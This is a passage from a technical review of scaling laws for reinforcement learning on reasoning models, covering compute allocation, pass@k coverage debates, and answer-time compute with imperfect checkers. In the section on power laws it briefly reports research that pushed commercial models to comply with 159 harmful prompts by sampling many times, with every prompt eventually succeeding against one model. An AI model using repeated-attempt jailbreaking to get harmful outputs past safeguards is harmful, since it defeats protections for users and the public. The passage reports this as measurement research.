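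The gains mostly stayed within mathematics. Scores rose on four other mathematics benchmarks, from school problems to AIME, but stayed nearly flat on the programming test HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles as training went on. A scaling law fitted to held-out mathematics problems is therefore of little use for predicting how more compute affects performance on programming, SuperGPQA or logic puzzles.

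### Why a power law here and a sigmoid elsewhere

A power law explains over 99% of the variation in Tan and colleagues' runs, but Khatri and colleagues found that one gave bad early forecasts of their own runs. These results are compatible because the two groups studied different stretches of training. Tan and colleagues stopped after one pass through the problems. Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first pass from their fits and continued training for thousands of updates, long enough for the pass rate to flatten.

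The small exponents also make it hard to detect a ceiling on performance. A power law in the error rate implies that errors eventually approach zero, but at k = 0.1 a hundredfold increase in compute still leaves 63% of them. Over such a range, a curve that falls toward zero can look nearly the same as one that levels off at a substantial error rate.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve of their own to the same data:

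L(N, D) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D0(N))^β)

D is the number of training problems. The first two terms are a floor that RL cannot get below, and the floor drops as the model grows. λ(N) is the share of errors that RL can remove, and D0 is the number of problems after which half of that share is gone. Write F for the floor. At D0, near its steepest point on logarithmic axes, the curve has a slope of

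(β/2) / (1 + 2F/λ)

This has the same form as k(N), with β/2 in place of Kmax and 2F/λ in place of N0/N. The power law in the main text therefore approximates the steep part of an S-curve.

The S-curve, fitted to the first 30% of training, closely matched the rest of each run. Its halfway point came after 3,600 to 5,900 problems, depending on the model, which is early in a pass of 53,000. The removable share rose from 0.07 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.33 at 32 billion parameters, and was 0.31 at 72 billion. Two of the curve's parameters for the largest model had to be fitted to that model's own data, so this curve also does not predict results for an untested size.

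The two groups therefore agree more than their formulas suggest. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) presents both equations as ways to interpret results and doesn't claim that either is universal. The power law is reasonable for forecasting a short run in which performance is still improving, but it gives no evidence that errors would keep falling towards zero in a long run.

### Varying the pretraining

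Tan's group used Qwen2.5 models that were already pretrained, so they could not vary how much text each was trained on. To vary this, Shen and colleagues pretrained their own chess models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. Before each of the 36 RL runs, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on puzzles with worked reasoning that consisted entirely of candidate moves and replies. They then ran RL on other puzzles.

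Their joint law predicts pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

R = f(Lpt) + g(N, T) · (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

Lpt is the next-token loss on held-out games after pretraining, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the RL compute. C_ref is a reference amount, set at 10^20 operations. The function f gives the pass rate at that reference, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute:

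f(Lpt) = 0.031 + 130 · e^(−12.85·Lpt)

g(N, T) = a + b · log10 T + c · log10 N

With this f, lowering the pretraining loss by 0.05 nearly doubles the part of the pass rate above 3%. The researchers refitted the law for the slope four times, leaving out one model size each time, and found b between 0.016 and 0.019 and c between 0.004 and 0.014. Ten times as much pretraining text therefore adds 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and ten times as many parameters adds 0.4 to 1.4 points.

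The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the level after RL rose from 0.93 at 10^16 operations of RL compute to 0.99 at 10^20. The law's slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. Pretraining loss predicted performance better after a lot of RL than before it. An exponential curve explained 98% of the variation in scores at the reference compute, but only 70% before RL began.

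Part of that difference may be statistical. Each level at the reference comes from a line through many checkpoints, which averages out noise. For the smallest models, that level is also an extrapolation. A 20-million-parameter model trained for the maximum of 5,000 steps would use less than 10^19 operations, so estimating its level at 10^20 means extending the line to at least ten times the compute covered by its data.

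The effects of loss and tokens are also less separate than in the formula, where loss sets the level and tokens set the slope. Pretraining loss also predicted the slope fairly well on these puzzles. And more pretraining can steepen the measured line simply by moving a weak model towards the middle of an S-shaped curve, where the curve is steepest.

Better pretraining also seems to raise the ceiling on RL performance. Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough to flatten, and sigmoids fitted to ten of them had ceilings from 0.12 to 0.47. Pretraining loss explained 90% of that variation. This is the most direct evidence that the limit of an RL run depends on the pretrained model as well as the RL recipe, though it comes from very small models. Shen and colleagues estimate that finding the ceilings of the larger models would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

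### Splitting a budget between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed total budget can pretrain for longer or start RL earlier. Shen and colleagues compared these options by taking checkpoints from different points in pretraining and spending the rest of the budget on RL. They counted six operations per parameter for each pretraining token and ten for each RL token: two to generate it, two to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and six to update the model on it.

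At small budgets, nearly all compute should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The researchers then used the joint law to predict how well hypothetical combinations of model size, pretraining text and RL compute would perform. The predicted best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. The best amount of pretraining text stayed close to what the Chinchilla approach recommends for the compute spent on pretraining.

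These percentages are imprecise because predicted performance is nearly flat around the best split, with a range of RL shares scoring within half a percentage point of the optimum. That whole range moves upward as the compute budget grows, so the rising trend is more believable than any particular share. The best split also depends on the measure used. For pass@16, more pretraining was often a better use of compute than more RL, which bears on whether RL adds new abilities.

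The law is less accurate for models larger than those used to fit it. When all runs of one size were left out of the fit, the typical error in predicting their pass rate was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the 680-million-parameter models, which are only 3.4 times larger than the next size down. Shen and colleagues treat 0.048 as a minimum for the error beyond the range they tested.

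They also tested for the same pattern in ordinary text. They pretrained one language model of about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical, and saved 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onwards. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and up to 3,000 steps of RL on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached higher pass rates after RL, and their slopes rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

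This experiment shows that the pattern also occurs outside chess, but it cannot test the law's two parts separately. With one model size and one pretraining run, loss falls steadily as tokens increase, so anything that correlates with loss will also correlate with the number of tokens. The experiment also does not test the recommended split of compute.

### Dividing RL compute between problems and attempts

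Once a developer has chosen a model and an RL budget, there is still the question of what to spend it on. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the number of answers generated during training as

C = Bp · n · M

where Bp is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. As with larger batches, more attempts make each update less noisy but leave fewer updates for the same budget. The researchers used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors to compare the options on three models of 4 billion to 8 billion parameters.

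The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and trying up to 2,048 brought no further improvement. On problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time, it levelled off earlier. With these harder problems, very large groups of attempts use much of the compute on problems that the model still cannot solve, and it learns nothing from those.

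On the easier problems, extra attempts during training mainly raised the share that the model got right four times out of four, while on the harder ones they raised the share that it got right at least once in four. Cheng, Xie and colleagues trace part of the benefit to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. At equal compute, runs with more attempts per problem improved more evenly across the training set and left fewer problems with a pass rate near zero.

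The number of problems per batch mattered less than the number of attempts per problem. On the easier set, changing the number of problems moved the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts. On the harder set, the effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Khatri and colleagues saw no trend when they varied the number of attempts at constant batch size, but they tried only 8 to 32, a small part of the range here. Tan's group tried 4 to 32 attempts on 7-billion-parameter models and also found that more attempts per problem became the better choice as compute increased.

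More compute per problem cannot make up for having too few problems. With 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500 problems, performance was best at 256 attempts, and 512 led to overfitting. Tan's 7-billion-parameter model also overfitted with about 500 different problems.

If another model scores the answers, it also uses part of the compute budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared five reward systems on a 3-billion-parameter model. With rule-based rewards, training reward was highest when about 72% of compute went to updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning steps, training reward was highest at about 44%. But the best runs under the five systems scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 benchmark questions, a spread smaller than the sampling error of a single score. The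 study shows that RL compute figures should include the judge, but it gives no good reason to prefer one allocation.

### What carries over to larger systems

RL outside language gives some idea of which parts of a scaling law survive a change of task. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman trained agents on three video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. Measuring performance I by the compute needed to match it, they found

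I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Ec/E)^αE

where E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols besides N are fitted constants. This has almost the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' law for language models. It implies that the best model size grows as a power of compute, with exponents from 0.40 to 0.80 depending on the task. The usual figure for language pretraining is about 0.5, and Hilton and colleagues considered their measurements too uncertain to rule out a common value.

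The coefficients differed far more than the exponents. A Dota 2 agent needed about 2,000 times as much training as a digit-labelling model of the same size to use its compute efficiently, even though the two tasks had similar exponents. Part of the reason may be the delay between an action and its reward. When the researchers spread credit for each reward over more past actions in the digit task, the training needed grew roughly in proportion, and the exponent changed little.

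In CoinRun, one of the video games, each attempt either succeeds or fails, like an attempt at a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.40 for the easy version and 0.48 for the hard one. Ten times the compute therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 2.5 to 3, provided that model size also grew at the best rate. The odds also seem to be a sensible scale for comparing language models that start from very different pass rates.

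Larger models do not always perform better, even within one game. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind team found that, in the survival game Craftax, a larger agent beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at three times that compute, and led again at 10^15. Between 10^14 and 10^15 operations, the agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped practising combat, and the team suggests that replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity. For both games in the study, fitted curves still predicted win rates to within about 6 percentage points when extrapolated to ten times the compute. At a hundred times, both predictions were about 11 points too high.

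For frontier language models, the finding that stronger pretrained models score higher after RL is therefore more reliable than the constants fitted to it. The finding held in chess, in the 1-billion-parameter mathematics test, and within both the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. Khatri and colleagues' larger model also had the higher performance ceiling. These experiments differ enough that they are unlikely to agree by chance.

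The recommended RL share of 20% to 28% has much weaker support. Chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens, need no knowledge of the world, and have every move scored exactly. Pretraining also reduces loss faster in chess. The fitted exponents imply that ten times the compute leaves about 56% of the reducible loss in chess, but between 66% and 70% in language, depending on which published fit is used. The best point to switch from pretraining to RL could easily differ too. Neither study measures this trade-off at the scale where companies face it, because Tan's runs reach 72 billion parameters without varying pretraining, and Shen's vary pretraining only up to about 1 billion parameters.

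## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

RL can raise a model's pass rate by making it more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, or by enabling it to solve problems it could not solve before. If RL only improved reliability, no amount of it could raise pass@1 above the share of problems that the base model (the model before RL) solves at least once in many attempts. Raising that limit would take better pretraining. If RL also enables a model to solve new problems, more RL compute can raise the limit. Experiments show both effects, sometimes in the same run. In open experiments on mathematics, most of the gain is in reliability, and models often stop solving some problems that they solved on rare attempts before RL.

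### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained versions did much better with a single attempt, but the base models improved more with extra attempts and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

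To see how the gap develops, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 held-out ones.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
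| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 on held-out problems and little of the loss in pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. By the end, the model had gone through its training problems about 29 times. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern over 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. On two of the harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose from 26% to 37% in the first five passes, while pass@256 fell from 80% to 75%. The other 15 passes raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6.

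Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model missed, and missed four that the base model solved. The researchers conclude that the reasoning of RL-trained models was already present in their base models.

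As further support, they found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers to two AIME problems. This is weaker evidence because they used perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in an answer. If the base model gave one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in 10,000, that token would raise the perplexity by less than 1%.

By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning on its reasoning traces outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. A model of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems, and the dispute is about whether RL can achieve this without a teacher model.

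### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

For large k, changes in pass@k come almost entirely from problems that a model rarely solves. In the invented example below, RL doubles the success rate on 50 problems, makes 40 hard ones much harder to solve, and makes 10 impossible ones solvable. The last two columns give the expected number of problems solved.

| Problems | Success per attempt, before → after RL | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
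|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% → 80% | 20 → 40 | 50 → 50 |
| 40 | 2% → 0.1% | 0.8 → 0.04 | 39.8 → 9.0 |
| 10 | 0% → 5% | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 10 |
| All 100 | | 20.8 → 40.5 | 89.8 → 69.0 |

Pass@1 nearly doubles, but pass@256 falls by 21 points, even though the model has learned to solve ten problems it couldn't solve before. Pass@k can therefore fall even when RL adds new abilities.

This is Chen and colleagues' main objection to the conclusion of Yue's group. They tracked the problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in RL, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Chance can explain part of the change in both directions. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, it has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training in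 between.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a reason why RL makes models worse at problems they rarely solve. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups still contain no right answer. Updates on other problems change the same parameters and make the model more likely to use its usual approaches, so a rare correct approach can disappear before RL has sampled it often enough to strengthen it.

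Zhou notes that optimising the usual objective exactly, including its penalty for drifting from the base model, would not have this effect, because it would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, including the hardest. The effect comes from learning from small samples, so larger groups should reduce it. Yue and colleagues found that raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

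### Runs in which coverage grew

RL does not always shrink coverage, the share of problems a model solves within a large number of attempts. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged RL widened it. Cheng and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with *ProRL*, in that large gains tend to appear where the base model's coverage is low. The table shows their results for the 14-billion-parameter model described earlier, before and after RL on mathematics. BoxNet is a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning exercises with automatic checkers.

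| Benchmark | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73% → 87% | 98% → 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37% → 46% | 100% → 97% |
| CodeContests | 20% → 26% | 63% → 64% |
| BoxNet | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |

The direction of the change also depended on the training problems and the base model. Adding coding problems to the training set raised coverage on BoxNet further, to 67%, but lowered it to 60% on CodeContests. When the researchers trained a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, its pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9% to 7%, while its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%.

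Success rates on single problems can change more than these averages. One CodeContests problem asks for a sum over all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts by sorting the list first. After RL on mathematics and code, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs were too slow. Zhou's explanation doesn't fit this case well, since all the attempts in a group rarely fail when the success rate is 37%. The reward may instead have given slow programs partial credit in training, because it was the fraction of tests passed.

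On another CodeContests problem, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model succeeded 74 times. If the base model's success rate were above 0.29%, it would have had at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so RL probably raised the rate at least 25-fold.

Cheng and colleagues also examined how the models solved problems. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions, then used another language model to group the answers by main method, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. RL reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

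That percentage overstates how many methods were new, because 16 answers are a small sample. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search, which is much faster. But the base model had used binary search on another question in the same study, so RL may have taught it when to use a method it already knew. That would improve its problem-solving without adding a new technique.

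Cheng and colleagues theorize that RL can widen or narrow coverage just by shifting probability among strategies the base model already has. In their theory, coverage at N attempts grows when RL raises a valid strategy's probability from well below 1/N to well above it, and shrinks when RL suppresses the strategies needed to solve a problem.

### What RL does to individual chess moves

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move and know which move is correct. Shen and colleagues calculated these probabilities before and after RL, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, correct moves with a probability below 5% more often rose into the top three. But wrong moves that the model already ranked highly also gained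 probability more often, leaving the correct move outside the top three. This mixture helps explain why pass@1 rose steadily in their runs while pass@16 hardly moved in the larger models.

RL sharpened the model's preferences on average, but it also changed how the model ranked moves, in ways that depended on the position. Sharpening alone would raise every move's probability to the same power and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This formula fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

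A model that finds a move 4% of the time can already make it, and would do so at least once in about half of all sets of 16 attempts. Over several moves, however, a gain in reliability can amount to a new ability. If the model finds each of the four moves a puzzle requires 4% of the time, it would complete the sequence about once in 390,000 attempts. If RL on other puzzles raised each probability to 50%, it would complete the sequence once in 16 attempts. No realistic number of attempts would have shown that the base model could solve the puzzle, even though it could already make each move.

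### Is pass@k a fair test of ability?

A model can reach the right answer without sound reasoning if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. GPQA offers four options per question, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The base model's perfect pass@1024 on GPQA is therefore little evidence of sound reasoning, and the small drop after RL may only mean that the model now chooses the same wrong option more consistently.

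Yue and colleagues addressed this by reading the solutions to AIME 2024 problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, after removing problems that were easy to guess. The base model had at least one valid derivation for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six. These samples are very small. The coding results are stronger evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and base models overtook RL-trained ones on coding problems too. But Cheng and colleagues report that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model has the wider coverage.

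Small benchmarks add noise that extra attempts cannot remove. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved one of them three times and the other once. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the RL-trained model solved 24 times and the other once. A statistical test gives a p-value of 0.5 for each year, so neither change is good evidence of a real shift in coverage.

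Formatting also affects the comparison, because a checker may reject a correct solution if the answer is not in the expected form. Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule for extracting answers raised the base model's scores on every benchmark they used. They attribute some of the early gain from RL to better presentation of answers.

A more basic difficulty is that language models give every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would solve every problem, and RL could never add an ability in this sense. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic. But then whether an ability counts as new or just more reliable depends on the number chosen. If the success rate per attempt rises from 0.001% to 10%, that counts as a new ability at 1,024 attempts and as greater reliability at 10 million.

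### Training that preserves rare solutions

Standard RL maximises p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximising the logarithm of p instead, a method they call MaxRL. The logarithm can be written as a sum:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, maximising log p means improving pass@k for every k together, with weight 1/k. The gradient for each problem is 1/p times the standard one, so problems the model rarely solves count for more.

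MaxRL divides each advantage by the group's average reward, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. If only one answer in a group of 16 is right, its advantage is 15, compared with 3.9 in GRPO. With N attempts per problem, MaxRL's objective includes the terms up to pass@N, so larger groups bring it closer to maximising log p.

Tajwar and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to solve the same share of problems.

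Their smaller experiments suggest that repeating training problems causes much of the usual loss of coverage. A tiny model trained on a million different mazes improved its pass@k even at 2,048 attempts, including with GRPO. But when a 360-million-parameter model made up to 50 passes through a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO greatly reduced its coverage. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so repetition may not be the whole explanation.

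MaxRL still learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues updated a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, penalising the wrong answers it had sampled. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence here that RL can widen coverage without a teacher, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

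A teacher can also supply correct solutions when a model finds few or none itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained each of five models in three rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to 20 problems it rarely or never solved, then applied ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 finished 9.8 points above that of the base models, compared with 0.5 points below after GRPO alone. In this method, the new material came from the teacher's solutions, and RL made the model better at using it.

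### What remains disputed

Researchers largely agree that long RL on a fixed set of mathematics problems often reduces pass@k at large k. They disagree about whether this is a limit of RL or a fault of common training recipes. The results with MaxRL and with training only on unsolved problems support the view that the recipes are at fault. Yue and colleagues also limit their claim to current methods, and suggest that better exploration or larger training runs might change the result.

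The companies' published curves do not show whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Meta reports that pass@16 rose along with pass@1 during Muse Spark's training, but trained models usually fall behind their base models only when given many more than 16 attempts. On AIME 2024, Cheng and colleagues' model also improved at 16 attempts, from 51% to 67%. It was still ahead of its base model at 256 attempts and fell behind only at 1,024.

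The base model's coverage may limit scaling less than the dispute implies, because RL runs often level off far below it. The sigmoid fitted to that model's AIME 2024 scores had a ceiling of 36%, whereas the base model solved 90% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Even allowing for lucky guesses, a better recipe could raise pass@1 a long way without finding any new solutions. But on problems that the base model almost never solves, more RL compute would help only if RL can find new solutions or combine known steps in ways that the base model practically never does.

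## How does performance grow with more computation at answer time?

A trained model can score higher if it uses more compute on each question. On many reasoning benchmarks, the score increases linearly with the logarithm of compute over a wide range, and *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes an increase from 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute as fairly common. The score stops increasing when the model stops making progress, or when nobody can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

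Developers can use more compute at answer time in several ways. One is to have a model write a longer chain of thought. Researchers then plot its score against the tokens it uses, and the gains depend on how long it can keep making useful progress. Another is to have the model make many independent attempts. Researchers then plot the score against the number of attempts, and what limits the gains is usually the checker or vote that has to pick out a right answer. Several agents (copies of a model that divide up a task and exchange results) can also work together. The fair measure is their score against the total tokens they use, and the gains are limited by how much of the task they can do at the same time.

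### Many independent attempts

The best-known measurements of repeated attempts come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now long out of date. The researchers let models make up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, which is the same as pass@k. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model solved 0.27% of a sample of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% within 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. But none of the Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

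For most models and benchmarks, the researchers could describe the growth of coverage c with the number of attempts k by

−log c ≈ a·k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each curve. When c is close to 1, −log c is nearly equal to 1 − c, the share of problems still unsolved. The formula therefore says that the unsolved share eventually falls as a power of the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues call their fits less exact than pretraining laws, and one model's curve on a set of formal proofs clearly departed from the formula.

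### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising here. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k and is close to e^(−pk) for small p. At p = 5%, the chance of failure is 0.6% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 200. Under a power law with b = 0.5, doubling the attempts removes only 29% of the failures.

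Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of success rates across problems. Let f(p) be the density of problems with success rate p. The average share unsolved after k attempts is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When k is large, only problems with very small p contribute, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there. Replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−pk), and then writing u for pk, gives

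U(k) ≈ C · ∫ e^(−pk) · p^(b−1) dp = C · k^(−b) · ∫ e^(−u) · u^(b−1) du

The last integral runs from zero to infinity and doesn't depend on k. It is the gamma function, Γ(b), so

U(k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

For example, if b = 0.5 and the density is f(p) = 0.5·p^(−0.5), then C is 0.5, Γ(0.5) is about 1.77, and the unsolved share is about 0.886/√k. This gives 8.9% after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000. The average success rate is one in three. If every problem had exactly that rate, 100 attempts would leave practically nothing unsolved.

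The failures come from a small group of very hard problems. With this density, 10% of problems have a success rate below 1%, and about three quarters of those are still unsolved after 100 attempts. By then, the model has solved nearly all the problems with much higher success rates. After 10,000 attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with success rates below 0.01%, which make up 1% of the set. Once the number of attempts k is large enough, the chance that any given problem is still unsolved falls exponentially with k, but some harder problems always remain.

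Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in k requires a density of this form near zero. They checked the explanation on Pythia's mathematics results and on attempts to make commercial models comply with 159 harmful prompts. In both cases, failure rates on individual problems fell exponentially. One Llama 3 model had not followed a power law; its average failure rate fell faster than any power of k. Every harmful prompt had succeeded against that model within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of prompts with very low success rates to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

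The exponent b therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Removing the hardest problems from a benchmark would eventually turn its power law into an exponential. RL can also change the exponent. When it makes rarely solved problems even harder, as described in the previous section, the curve flattens at large k.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the same reasoning to forecast coverage. They fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculate the coverage curve from it. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. But 10,000 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero. If the model can never solve 3% of the problems, coverage will level off at 97%, which the fitted power law won't predict.

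### Choosing an answer without a reliable checker

A user who samples 10,000 answers from a model still has to find a correct one. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, but no such tool exists for most questions.

One substitute is a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on competition mathematics, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result Brown and colleagues got from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

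The accuracy of voting must level off because, with enough attempts, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model reaches the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Voting discards the rare right answers to hard problems that the power law in coverage depends on. A reward model could in principle recognise them, but searching through more answers also turns up more that the reward model overrates, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier.

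A faulty checker is harder to notice, because the measured score keeps rising. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right and a probability q of being wrong but passing the check, and the search stops at the first answer that passes. However many attempts the model makes, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + q)

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being correct and a probability q of being wrong but accepted by the checker. If q is 0.5%, an accepted answer is right 95% of the time when p is 10%, but only 17% of the time when p is 0.1%. The problems that a model appears to solve only after thousands of attempts mostly have a p this low, so as measured coverage climbs towards 100%, the additional solutions become mostly false.

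Checkers can also reject right answers. In Brown and colleagues' data, 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had a solution listed as correct that failed the problem's tests. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, though excluding these problems had little effect on the overall findings. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was marked wrong on all 10,000 attempts at only one grade-school mathematics problem, and that problem's answer key was wrong.

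### Effort and scores in current models

Most reasoning models now let the user choose how much the model thinks before answering. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with five or six effort settings each. A model's scores across such settings form an effort curve.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, plotted these curves for OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high effort. Scores usually rose with the number of tokens, and the larger model scored higher at every budget. The gain per token depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per token as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Three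 settings per model are too few to determine the shape of the curves.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a much wider range. It tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run exceeded the model's context window, a summary replaced the earlier part. The model could submit an answer, continue working and submit again. In half of the runs, it received feedback on whether each submission was correct.

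The table compares the largest budget commonly used in published evaluations with the study's limit, averaged over models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Benchmark | Token budgets compared | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
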